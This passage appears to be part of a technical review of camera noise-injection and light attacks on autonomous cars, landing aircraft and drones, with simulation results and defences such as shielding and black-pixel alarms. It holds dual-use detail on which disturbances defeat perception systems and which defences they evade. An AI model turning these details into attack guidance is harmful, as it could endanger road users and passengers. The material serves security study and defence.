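The researchers filmed the altered signs from distances between 45 and 4 metres and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then removed detections at the same rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard speed controller. The simulated car approached at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, ten times at each speed. It never crossed the stop line, even though the most effective patch had an average success rate of 71.2% against the detector.

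Much of that 71.2% miss rate would have occurred without the patch. The detector, YOLOv2, did not find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Without the patch, the paper's figures average to a miss rate of 66.4% over the same distances, so the patch added only about 5 percentage points. A different patch raised the miss rate of the newer YOLOv5 from 26% to 41%.

The remaining effect occurred mostly too far from the sign to affect braking. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One patch made YOLOv3 miss the sign more often from far away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames. The tracker was therefore already tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

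When Wang and colleagues optimised the patches for the distances that matter, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. The original result also depended on the car's settings. At 35 miles per hour, the original YOLOv5 patch caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker, when the car braked gently at 3.4 metres per second squared, but in none when it braked at 6. An existing attack that hid pedestrians with a patterned T-shirt was more dangerous than the original sign patches, and led to collisions in 60% to 100% of runs at 35 miles per hour.

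The simulation may also underestimate the original attacks, because it removed detections at random, which produces fewer long gaps than a disturbance that persists from frame to frame. A patch may lose its effect as the car approaches, but in noise injection a transmitter attached to the camera disturbs the image just as strongly when the obstacle is 10 metres away as when it is 100 metres away. Nearby objects are still easier to recognise.

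### Disturbed cameras in simulated driving

In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change what its camera records next. A small steering error can move the car to where the next image is harder to interpret, or the car can recover once the noise stops. Tests on recorded images cannot show either effect.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests of two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both are *end-to-end* models, which turn sensor data into driving decisions without the separately trained modules of a conventional system. Zhang and colleagues exclude such models from their graph, so its rules about trackers do not necessarily apply to them.

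The researchers disturbed only the camera images and left the other sensors, including lidar, intact. They simulated the blur from *Poltergeist* and the coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference on a busy 1,130-metre urban route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, a collision with a pedestrian by 0.5, and running a red light by 0.7.

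| Disturbance | Frames affected | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Severe stripes | Every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Severe stripes | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe stripes | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Blurring one frame in eleven, less than twice a second, reduced Transfuser's score to 36. Since the car completed the route, the penalties imply two collisions with other vehicles. Blurring every fourth frame added a collision with a pedestrian. A tracker in a conventional system would keep following objects through a one-frame gap, so the result suggests that end-to-end models can be more sensitive to brief disturbances than conventional systems.

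A low score can also result from a car barely moving rather than crashing. When stripes covered every frame, Transfuser completed only 0.26% of the route, about 3 metres, and incurred no penalties. A stationary car can obstruct traffic, but this is a very different failure from hitting a pedestrian.

The scores for stripes follow no clear pattern. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the stripes cover something important. Chance may explain much of the remaining variation, because the scores match the penalties for single runs and there was only one route. Interfuser ran out of time on that route without any attack because it drove so cautiously, yet it scored 100 with severe stripes in every eleventh frame. Differences of this size between individual runs are weak evidence about the effect of stripes. The evidence that blur impairs driving is stronger because both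 models did steadily worse as the share of blurred frames increased.

Random noise has also caused crashes in CARLA. *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) replaced 80% of the pixels in an ordinary camera's image with random black or white ones. The end-to-end model that drove the car used colour images and depth data. The experiment covered more than 160 drives and seven kinds of attack, including pixel noise.

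In one drive the car weaved across lanes but reached its destination. In another it alternated between accelerating and braking fully, then hit a roadside fence. In a third it hit a traffic light, recovered its route, and crashed again during a later attack even though a noise filter was active. The paper reports that the car's path still drifted by 30% to 45% with filtering. These drives show that severe noise can cause a crash, but they are selected examples, and the paper gives no crash rate for noise.

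The researchers also tested an *event camera*, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete images. They flooded it with false events, measured how unusual its data looked, and concluded that event cameras can make vehicles more secure. But because the camera was not connected to the driving model, the experiment cannot show whether a car that depended on it would have stayed on the road.

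### Small vehicles on a real track

Nguyen and colleagues injected noise into the camera images of small robot cars travelling at 1 to 2 metres per second. They ran ten trials per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack. They rated the noise as having a low to moderate effect on steering and little effect on processing speed.

Losing frames had even less effect on steering. Dropping or delaying frames cut the frame rate by about 75% but changed the steering value by less than 0.1. For comparison, false lane lines projected onto the track changed it by 0.27, and overwriting the network's output changed it by 0.72.

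Low speed helps to explain this. A 75% cut in the frame rate leaves 7.5 frames a second, so a car travels 27 centimetres between frames at 2 metres per second, but 2.7 metres at 20 metres per second. The robot cars also followed clearly marked tracks, where the last steering command often remains suitable for a while. In traffic, another vehicle may brake or change lanes between frames.

Optimised perturbations require a calculation that noise does not. In the tests, running this calculation on the robot car's own processor cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so some of the damage came from the delay.

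### Whether sensor fusion stops the error

Fusion can suppress a camera error or pass it on, depending on how much weight the camera has. Suppose that camera and radar both estimate the distance to a car 20 metres ahead, and that the software weights each estimate by the inverse of its expected variance:

$$d = \frac{d_c/\sigma_c^2 + d_r/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2}$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_r$ are the camera and radar estimates, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$ are their expected errors. Suppose noise changes the camera estimate to 30 metres, while the radar still gives 20. If the expected errors are 2 metres for the camera and 0.5 metres for the radar, the combined estimate is 20.6 metres. If those errors are swapped, it is 29.4 metres. The second system gives the camera more weight even though its estimate is wrong, because the expected errors come from normal operation.

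A similar choice arises when the sensors disagree about whether an object exists. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, a false object in the camera image can stop it. Requiring both sensors to agree protects against this, but an attacker can then prevent braking by hiding a pedestrian from the camera.

Tests on single components may overstate the danger. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested with sensor fusion, which driving systems commonly use. An object that disappears from one sensor's data may still appear in another's. This and the stop-sign experiment are good reasons not to treat a detector's miss rate as the probability of an accident.

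Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) argue in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a survey of 48 studies, that the fusion software that reconciles the sensors is itself a target. They cite an attack that places false lidar points where they are consistent with the camera image, so comparing the two sensors does not expose them. They also simulated a combined attack on camera and lidar, using an infrared laser and false lidar signals, and report that it created false objects with high confidence.

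The combined attack shows that agreement between sensors does not prove that an object is real. But the attack was carried out only in simulation, and it requires an attacker to deceive both sensors about the same place at the same time, which random camera noise does not do.

Fusion can also create an error that neither sensor makes alone. When Zhang and colleagues delayed recorded lidar data by one second, a network that combined it with camera images missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead, although the data from each sensor was accurate for the moment it was recorded.

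Networks that combine sensors can depend so heavily on the camera that intact data from another sensor does not compensate for camera noise. This weakness is simpler than either survey's main argument and has more support in the case of camera noise. Zhou and colleagues found it with camera and radar in their 2026 experiments, and the collisions in *AD²* happened while the lidar was working normally. These were research models, and a production system might weight its sensors differently or check them against each other. Neither lidar nor radar can fully replace the camera, though, because neither can detect the colour of a traffic light.

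### The record on public roads

All the camera attacks described so far were experiments by researchers. The two surveys review academic papers and might not include crimes, so they do not rule out that someone has attacked a car's camera on a public road. Investigators might also have mistaken an attack for a camera fault.

The experiments closest to real traffic did not test how the car would respond. Ji and colleagues tested their sound attack while driving through a city, but the camera was a phone that did not control the car. The FLASH lamp affected OpenPilot's display, but the car was parked.

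Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) between July 2021 and May 2024, but this total covers crashes with any cause and does not show how many involved a degraded image.

Natural loss of visibility is more direct evidence that poor images can affect driving in production cars. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The investigation followed four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

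Opening an investigation does not establish that the software caused the crashes, and the driver was supposed to be supervising it. Glare and fog also differ from injected noise because they usually affect a stretch of road that other drivers can see is hazardous. Noise injected into one car's camera gives other drivers no reason to slow down.

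## Effects on aircraft and drones

Unlike a car, an aeroplane on its final approach cannot stop if a camera fails, but it can usually break off the landing, climb and try again. It also has instruments that work without light, whereas small drones often depend on cameras to hold their position and avoid obstacles.

### What cameras do in flight

Commercial drones use a downward-facing camera to measure their movement over the ground, and pairs of cameras to measure the distance to obstacles.

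On larger aircraft, steering by camera is mostly experimental. Airliners can land automatically, but they do it by following radio signals from the ground. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public collection of runway images, says that in good visibility the pilot still has to see the runway during the final phase. It describes camera systems from Airbus and the company Daedalean as research and development. An Airbus-led team was still working on the technique in 2026, when *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on recorded landings and named certification as one of its challenges.

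Cameras are appealing as landing aids partly because they avoid radio interference. Aircraft and vehicles near the runway can distort the radio signals that guide landings, so controllers have to keep areas clear, which reduces the number of landings. Newer systems based on satellite navigation are vulnerable to jamming and false signals. However, an attacker can still interfere with a camera by injecting noise into its input.

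Taxiing by camera is also experimental. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) describes TaxiNet as a research prototype, a network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024), Bansal, Wang and colleagues tested camera guidance for air taxis that land vertically, but only in a simulator.

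Aircraft and drones can also use cameras to detect other aircraft, which appear very small until shortly before a collision. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is only 10 pixels wide at a distance of 2 kilometres. If the two aircraft approach each other head-on at 60 metres per second each, they meet 17 seconds later. Noise hides small objects most easily, so it could delay detection for much of that time.

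### From runway corners to a position

The system in Klushyn and colleagues' work calculates the aircraft's position in three steps:

1. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in the image. It also estimates how uncertain each corner's position is.
2. Software looks up the real coordinates of the corners in an aeronautical database and calculates where the camera must be for them to appear where the network found them.
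3. A *Kalman filter* combines this position with data from other instruments, such as satellite navigation, inertial sensors and a radio altimeter. The combined estimate can then guide the landing.

The second step chooses the camera position $t$ that minimises

$$\sum_k \big(y_k - \pi(X_k, t)\big)^{\top} \Sigma_k^{-1} \big(y_k - \pi(X_k, t)\big)$$

where $y_k$ is the place in the image where the network found corner $k$, $X_k$ is the corner's real position, and $\pi(X_k, t)$ is where it would appear to a camera at $t$. The matrix $\Sigma_k$ describes the estimated uncertainty, so an uncertain corner has less influence. If inertial sensors supply the direction in which the aircraft is pointing, two corners can be enough. A stripe that hides one corner therefore need not stop the calculation, but one that shifts a corner makes the result wrong.

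For a simplified example, suppose that the camera has a focal length of $f$ = 2,000 pixels and the runway is $W$ = 45 metres wide. At a distance $D$, the near end of the runway appears $w = fW/D$ pixels wide. The software can reverse this to get the distance, $D = fW/w$. If noise makes the runway appear $\delta$ pixels too narrow, the distance error is approximately

$$\Delta D \approx \frac{D^2 \delta}{fW}$$

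If noise instead moves the whole runway sideways by $\delta$ pixels and the software already knows the aircraft's heading, the sideways error is $D\delta/f$. An error of 2 pixels has these effects:

| True distance | Width of the runway in the image | Distance error if it appears 2 pixels too narrow | Sideways error if it appears 2 pixels to one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 30 pixels | 214 m | 3 m |
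| 1,000 m | 90 pixels | 23 m | 1 m |
| 500 m | 180 pixels | 6 m | 0.5 m |

The same 2-pixel error in the image causes a distance error almost 40 times as large at 3,000 metres as at 500 metres. Klushyn and colleagues likewise found that small image errors grow disproportionately at long range, where the runway covers few pixels. There is also more time to correct errors at that range, since an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second takes 43 seconds to cover 3,000 metres.

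If the software must also estimate the aircraft's heading and pitch from the image, it will attribute a shift of all four corners mostly to a change in where the aircraft is pointing. The error then appears as an angle instead of a distance.

### How much error a landing controller tolerates

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) measured how large the errors in these estimates can be before a landing goes wrong. The researchers built a camera-based landing system for a Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engined aircraft, in the flight simulator X-Plane. They then replaced the camera's estimates with the true position and speed, and added errors to one quantity at a time. A search program looked for errors within set limits that would make the aircraft break the rules for a stable approach, such as a sideways speed of no more than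 1.5 metres per second. The researchers widened the limits until the program found such errors.

| Quantity | Error the controller tolerated | Average error of the camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | ±15% | 4.4 m |
| Sideways position | ±6.5 m | 0.28 m |
| Height above the runway | ±16% | 0.69 m |
| Roll | ±2° | 0.07° |
| Pitch | ±6° | 0.06° |
| Heading | ±2.5° | 0.04° |

The controller tolerated a sideways error more than 20 times the camera system's average error. With the camera system on, the approach met all the rules when it started on the correct path.

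These limits are probably too generous. The program tried only five sets of errors at each limit, so a longer search might have found a failure at a lower limit. It also disturbed only one quantity at a time, with no wind, whereas a damaged image can cause errors in distance, height and heading at once. However, an aircraft can break a rule without crashing. The researchers checked their rules against recordings of two real flights, and both had broken the rule on forward speed.

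The study models noise rather than an attacker, but it looks for the most harmful errors within each limit, so it is more relevant to attacks than a test with random errors.

With the example camera at 800 metres, where the tests began, noise would have to shift the corners by 16 pixels to cause a sideways error of 6.5 metres. The aircraft should be about 48 metres above the runway at that point, so an error of 16% of its height would be 7.7 metres, or 19 pixels. Random noise in single pixels is unlikely to move all four corners that far in the same direction.

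Lost rows could cause a height error just beyond the limit. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated interference, an image with 20 stripes had lost about 40 rows. If the runway is halfway down the image, roughly 20 of those rows are above it, so the runway appears about 20 pixels too high. Software that takes the pitch from other sensors would then calculate a height 8 metres too low. The interference would have to continue over many frames, and the stripes might stop the network from finding the runway at all.

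A second instrument can remove most of this height error. When Shoouri and colleagues measured height with a barometer instead of the camera, the average error fell from 0.69 to 0.03 metres.

The camera system's errors also affected what the camera saw next. When the aircraft began its approach off the correct path, the controller with perfect data could recover from sideways deviations of up to 6 metres on one side and 7 metres on the other. With the camera system, these limits fell to 4 and 6 metres. In the worst failures, the aircraft swung so far that the runway left the picture, and the software could no longer calculate a sensible position.

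### Which light makes a landing unsafe

Shoouri and colleagues did not vary the lighting, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, looked for the lighting conditions under which a camera-based landing stays safe. A *perception contract* sets bounds on the camera system's estimate for every position of the aircraft. The bounds must contain the camera system's actual estimates and be tight enough that the aircraft stays safe whichever estimate within them the controller receives.

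The researchers varied the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun in a simulator. Their program learned the bounds from images and calculated everywhere the aircraft might go. If part of that region was unsafe, the program discarded the lighting conditions that caused the largest errors and tried again. After 12 rounds, the entire calculated region was safe under the remaining conditions.

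All 30 simulated landings within those conditions were safe, and 8 of 10 outside them failed. In this study, a landing failed if the aircraft left a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The aircraft then has to abandon the approach, but it does not necessarily crash.

The guarantee is weaker than a complete proof because the bounds need to hold for only 90% of estimates. The number of images follows from a standard statistical inequality. To be 99.9% certain that the measured share is no more than one percentage point too high, the researchers needed

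$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.001}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 34{,}500$$

images, and they used 40,000. The measured share was 92.4%. One of the 30 safe landings still left the calculated region because some of its estimates were outside the bounds.

At certain sun angles, the network worked reliably in darker surroundings, but when the surroundings were at nearly normal brightness, glare made the runway so bright that the network could not find its corners. This resembles saturation by an attacker's lamp, although Li and colleagues modelled the sun, not an attacker. Their percentages apply to the mixture of lighting conditions from which they drew their images, and an attacker could choose a condition that is rare in that mixture.

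### When the system underestimates its own error

A Kalman filter gives more weight to measurements with smaller expected errors, as it does when a car combines camera and radar. It can therefore discount a bad camera measurement only if the camera system reports a realistic uncertainty. To estimate this uncertainty, Klushyn and colleagues left an existing runway network unchanged and added a part that predicts how far each estimated runway corner is likely to be from its true position. They used more than a million real images from landings in daylight, twilight and darkness, beginning about 6 kilometres from the runway. On ordinary images, the predictions matched the actual errors well. The estimated uncertainty of the aircraft's calculated position was less accurate, partly because the calculation assumes that the camera is perfectly calibrated.

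In fog at Charlotte airport in North Carolina, the network failed in several frames, and the predicted uncertainty did not consistently reveal the failures. The part added to predict uncertainty had learned from errors on training images that did not represent such fog. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a filter would then give too much weight to the camera. They did not test injected noise, but stripes across an image of a runway are also unlike the training images, so the same failure is plausible.

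Injected noise could also violate the filter's assumption that errors in successive images are independent. Klushyn and colleagues calculate each position from a single image, without smoothing or tracking, for this reason. If the same stripe shifts the calculated position by 10 metres in every image, the errors do not cancel over time as independent errors would.

### Steering an aircraft off the taxiway

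Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, compared random and optimised disturbances in a closed-loop test. A simulated Cessna 208B taxied at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing taking one picture a second. The software cropped each picture and shrank it to 8 × 16 grey values. From these 128 values, a small network estimated the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, $d$, and its heading error, $\theta$. The controller then set the rudder to

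$$r = 0.015\,d + 0.008\,\theta$$

Without any disturbance, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never more than about a metre away in 400 runs.

The researchers then allowed each of the 128 values to change by up to a fixed amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each picture, a program for the mathematical analysis of neural networks calculated the change with the greatest effect on the rudder. A second program chose the direction and strength of the push at each moment, using *adaptive stress testing*, a search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Failure meant being more than 10 metres from the centreline.

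| Disturbance | Largest change per value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.020 | Stayed within 5 m |
| Optimised | 0.027 | No failure found |
| Optimised | 0.028 | Failure after 26 pictures |
| Optimised | 0.035 | Failure after 21 pictures |
| Optimised | 0.040 | Failure after 11 pictures |
| Best of 5,000 random ones per picture | 0.035 | Stayed within 5 m |

A change of 0.028 is about 7 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The random disturbances had much less effect, even though the program tried 5,000 for each picture and kept the most effective one. The linear classifier from the comparison with digital adversarial examples roughly explains why. With 128 equal weights, an optimised change shifts the output about 20 times as far as typical random noise spread evenly between the same limits, while the best of 5,000 random attempts shifts it only about 3.7 times as far. Real injected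 noise would be weaker still, because the attacker cannot try thousands of versions of each frame and keep the best.

At a strength of 0.035, the disturbances forced the aircraft off the taxiway by turning it first right, then sharply left across the centreline. Pushing it steadily to the left did not work. The turn also had to be timed so that the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easiest to fool. The disturbances mainly darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges.

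Julian and colleagues present their method as a way to find weaknesses, not as a model of an attacker. But their disturbances are in effect digital adversarial examples, which an attacker would have to sustain for many seconds.

An aircraft that stays within 5 metres of the centreline under random noise could still be too far from it. Boeing required TaxiNet, which performs the same task, to stay within 1.5 metres, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

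The researchers also added the noise after the software had shrunk the picture, and shrinking changes how camera noise behaves. The software divided the full picture into boxes of 256 pixels and averaged only the 16 brightest in each, so 16 falsely bright pixels, 6% of a box, could determine the box's value. Radio interference sometimes severely corrupts a minority of pixels, so a network that copes with mild noise in the small picture might still fail when the noise enters at the camera.

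### Drones that measure their own drift

Many drones correct for wind drift while hovering by using *optical flow*, the apparent movement of the ground between two pictures from a downward-facing camera. The University of Padua's *Drones security and Privacy*, a set of course slides, explains that the software picks out easily recognisable points on the ground and follows them from picture to picture. It assumes that the ground is stationary, so it treats any movement of the points as drift by the drone.

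For a level camera at height $h$ with a focal length of $f$ pixels, a shift of $p$ pixels in a time $\Delta t$ indicates a speed of

$$v = \frac{h\,p}{f\,\Delta t}$$

If the camera has a focal length of 300 pixels and records 30 frames per second, a false shift of 1 pixel per frame indicates a drift of 0.2 metres per second at a height of 2 metres, and 1 metre per second at 10 metres. The controller then flies the drone in the opposite direction to correct the false drift.

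*Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (Davidson, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that exploits optical flow to influence where a drone flies. Moving a pattern over the ground would change the scene rather than inject noise, but false movement added inside the camera would also distort the optical flow calculation.

Random noise is poorly suited to steering a drone the way a moving pattern can, because it does not move consistently in one direction. It is more likely to make the software lose the points it is following. A stripe that stays in the same place in every picture could hide real movement. If the software follows the stripe's edges, the drone seems stationary while the wind carries it away.

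A drone can detect false drift outdoors by comparing its camera data with satellite navigation, but indoors it may have little else to compare with the camera. Inertial sensors help only briefly, because their own errors accumulate.

### False obstacles from light

Many drones measure distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same place. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and the object's positions differ by $s$ pixels, its distance is

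$$Z = \frac{fB}{s}$$

In a stereo pair with a focal length of 400 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, a tree 20 metres away appears shifted by 2 pixels between the two pictures. If a lamp causes bright spots in both pictures and the software matches two spots that are 20 pixels apart, it calculates an obstacle 2 metres away.

*DoubleStar* (2021) used lamps to create false distances in a commercial drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, and in two stereo cameras for robots, the ZED and Intel's RealSense D415. Three neural networks that calculate distance from pairs of pictures also produced false depths. A second camera gives little protection because the same lamps shine into both.

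The consequences depend on how the drone responds to the false obstacle. It may only waste battery if it stops and hovers, but it could hit a real object if it swerves in a narrow space. *DoubleStar* tested a physical attack on real drone hardware, but the equipment dates from before 2022 and does not represent current models.

Poor visibility alone can also make a drone fail. In their second case study, Li and colleagues simulated a drone that flew through a series of gates and calculated its position by comparing camera images with expected views. It completed all 20 test flights in the range of light and fog that their program had classed as safe, but left the permitted path in 19 of 20 flights outside that range. The expected views did not account for lighting, so a darker or foggier image could look like the view from another position. The researchers modelled natural conditions, but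 added light could cause a similar mismatch.

More recent attacks can target the camera's mount instead of the picture, as *Banshee* demonstrated with sound in 2026. Radio interference has a short range, which makes it harder to use against a flying drone, so an attacker would probably have to attach the transmitter to the drone before take-off.

### Laser strikes and crewed aircraft

People on the ground already point lasers at crewed aircraft. Pilots report these incidents because the light distracts or dazzles them, so the official totals count what pilots noticed in the cockpit. These reports are evidence that a laser on the ground can hit an aircraft in flight, but they do not establish whether the light reached a camera or how it affected the image.

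Lasers also affect eyes and cameras differently. A dazzled pilot may see an afterimage once the beam has gone, while an undamaged sensor may recover within a few frames because it starts each exposure afresh. However, a fixed camera cannot look away from the beam as a pilot can. Blinding a camera may not affect the flight at all if the pilot is landing by hand, so the number of laser strikes is a poor measure of the risk to camera-guided landing.

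Experiments on cars are a poor guide to how these attacks would affect aircraft. Yan and colleagues' laser attack on a moving vehicle's camera worked from just over 40 metres, whereas a landing system has to detect the runway from several kilometres away. An aircraft's camera also has a different housing and view, and the software can check its results against other navigation instruments.

None of the landing and taxiing studies physically injected noise into the camera of a crewed aircraft. Shoouri et al., Li et al. and Julian et al. worked in simulators, and Klushyn et al. used real images but no attacker. The survey by Zhang et al. covers attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, but not on crewed aircraft. These studies therefore provide no success rate for such an attack and no measured distance from which it would work.

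## Detecting injected noise and limiting its effect

No single defence covers every way of injecting noise into a camera. A metal housing keeps out radio waves but has to let in light, and a check that detects radio interference may miss a laser. The table lists the main defences in the order a disturbance reaches them.

| Defence | What it can stop or reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
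| Shielding and electrical filters | Radio interference | Light, sound, altered data | Weight and space |
| Optical filters | Infrared light | Visible light | Less light at night |
| Changes in exposure timing | Light stripes at a chosen height | Blinding | A different sensor, or irregular frames |
| Optically black pixels | Radio interference | Light, sound, altered data | Changes to the sensor's firmware |
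| Checksums and authentication | Lost rows, altered data | Disturbances in the analogue signal | Processing and delay |
| Exposure rejection | Pulsed light | Disturbances that affect all exposures alike | Delay, less dynamic range |
| Image restoration | Random noise, brief gaps | Gaps that last | Processing, invented detail |
| Training with noise | Disturbances like those in training | Unfamiliar disturbances | Retraining every network |
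| Randomised smoothing | Very small changes | Stripes and blur | Many network runs per image |
| Comparison across frames and sensors | Damage to one camera | Damage common to all | Extra sensors, false alarms |
| Safe fallback | Consequences of a recognised fault | Unrecognised faults | Interrupted journeys |

### Shields, filters and exposure timing

A metal housing and a shielded cable weaken radio waves before they reach the circuits. If a shield reduces the field to a tenth, an attacker at the same distance needs 100 times the power, because power grows with the square of the field. But a camera needs openings for its lens and cable, and Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2024 work on simulated stripes that such openings weaken a shield. They also note that limits on weight and size make shielding difficult in aviation. Electrical filters can remove frequencies that the camera doesn't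 use, but not interference at the frequencies that carry the image.

Engineers can also measure the interference directly. The 2026 study of covered pixels by Zhang and colleagues reviews several methods that need extra hardware, including separate radio detectors and a spare wire that picks up the same interference as the real one. Duplicating a whole image sensor for comparison is impractical because small differences between the two circuits would cause false alarms and missed attacks.

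The simplest protection against sound attacks is to omit image stabilisation, which a camera bolted firmly to a car may not need. If a camera does need it, a filter between the motion sensor and its analogue-to-digital converter can remove vibrations too fast for the converter to sample accurately.

An infrared filter blocks light from the kind of lamps that misled a Tesla in 2021, but it cannot block visible light. A filter that blocks one laser colour helps little if the attacker can choose another, and blocking many colours would remove information the camera needs.

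*Invisible Perturbations* explains that a *global shutter* prevents stripes by exposing the whole sensor at once, so a flash brightens the entire frame instead of a few rows. The flash can still blind the camera. With a rolling shutter, small random shifts in timing would move the stripe, which would hinder an attacker who needs to recolour a traffic light but not one who only needs a stripe somewhere in the frame. Domeke and colleagues suggest such shifts as a defence against their pulsed-light attack, FLASH, but have not tested them. They warn that the camera's driver or firmware would have to support the shifts, and that software that relies on regular frames might not work properly.

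Kühr and colleagues demonstrated in 2024 that high-dynamic-range imaging can help against blinding. In the earlier example, a lamp made a coat and a wall look identical by filling their pixels to the limit. An exposure a quarter as long would collect only 2,750 electrons from the coat and 3,500 from the wall, so the camera could tell them apart again. However, a camera that takes its short and long exposures one after another is a possible target for FLASH.

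### Optically black pixels as an alarm

A bright dot in a street scene may be interference or a distant headlamp. Optically black pixels avoid this ambiguity because no light reaches them, but radio interference still changes their values. Zhang and colleagues used these pixels to build an alarm that detects the interference.

Without an attack, the value $K$ of a black pixel is only noise, $n$. Let $N(x)$ be the probability that the noise is at most $x$. The designer chooses a small false-alarm rate $\epsilon$ and sets the threshold

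$$\theta = N^{-1}(1-\epsilon)$$

The alarm goes off if $K$ exceeds the threshold $\theta$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, one undisturbed value in a thousand is above $\theta$. The paper prints the formula for $\theta$ as $N^{-1}(\epsilon)$, but this would put the threshold at the bottom of the noise range, and nearly every value would trigger the alarm.

If interference raises a black pixel's value by $\delta$, the pixel stays below the threshold only if $n + \delta \le \theta$, which has a probability of $N(\theta - \delta)$. An attacker who disturbs $r$ rows has to avoid detection in all of them. If the noise is independent from row to row, the probability of this is

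$$\big(N(\theta-\delta)\big)^r$$

Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of avoiding detection in any one row. Over 100 independent rows, the chance is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If the noise were identical in all rows, the chance would remain 0.9. Fluctuations in the supply voltage can affect many rows in the same way, so the true chance may lie between these values. The formula also assumes that interference raises the values. A one-sided threshold would miss a disturbance that only lowered them.

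Most manufacturers do not give users access to the black pixels. Zhang and colleagues therefore covered ordinary pixels with opaque material and read their raw values. The covered pixels have the same structure as black pixels, so they are a reasonable substitute, but the experiment did not test the manufacturers' own black pixels.

The most effective measure was the standard deviation of the covered pixels' values in a frame. In the table, *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed frame has a higher standard deviation than a randomly chosen undisturbed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The *equal error rate* is the fraction of disturbed frames the alarm misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same fraction of undisturbed frames.

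| Sensor | Covered columns used | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 0.996 | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 16 | 0.980 | 4.2% |
| IMX708 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.9% |
| IMX378 | 4 | 0.991 | 1.2% |

The simpler rule, which flags a frame if any single value is too high, did about as well on the first sensor, with an AUC of 0.996 and an equal error rate of 2.5%. Its error rate rose to 10.8% with one covered column instead of 16, and to 18.8% with 16 columns but only three or four rows. A brief disturbance can miss a few rows, so the alarm needs to sample the whole height of the frame.

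The alarm took only 0.135 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, compared with 100 to 200 milliseconds for a neural network that the researchers also tried. It detected interference so weak that the coloured stripes were barely visible.

Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds to balance the two kinds of error in these recordings, so error rates on new recordings could be higher, for example near a legitimate transmitter. They say the method may not carry over to CCD cameras, where an attacker can disturb individual pixels and might leave the black ones untouched. They report that an unnamed leading sensor manufacturer has confirmed that the method is feasible in its products.

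### Checks on the data link

A receiver that discards damaged rows, as in *GlitchHiker*, could report them to the driving software. Jiang and colleagues proposed a protocol change for this purpose.

The receiver could also limit the damage by filling the gap with the row two places above, which has the same order of colours. The rows below would then keep their correct positions and colours. The receiver would need to know which row was missing, and the copied row would contain slightly wrong detail, but hundreds of others would remain intact.

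This would not help against the coloured bands in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, which appeared without packet loss.

Altered data in the vehicle's network needs a different check. A checksum is not enough, because malicious software can calculate a valid one. If the camera instead uses a secret key to add an *authentication code* to its frames, the processor can reject frames forged without that key. At 30 frames a second, a camera like the one in Peri and Wool's test car produces about 70 megabytes of data per second, and the system would have to authenticate all of it without missing its deadlines. Authentication fails if the attacker controls the component that holds the key.

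### Rejecting an exposure that contradicts the others

FLASH works because its pulses add a disproportionate amount of light to some of the exposures that a camera combines. The resulting mismatch between exposures is easiest to detect before the camera combines them.

In the earlier example of a pulsed lamp, the short exposure indicated a road brightness of 2 and the long one indicated 6. If a third exposure also indicated 2, the camera could discard the long one and use the other two. With only two exposures, the camera could detect that they differed, but it would need to compare them with earlier frames to identify the wrong one.

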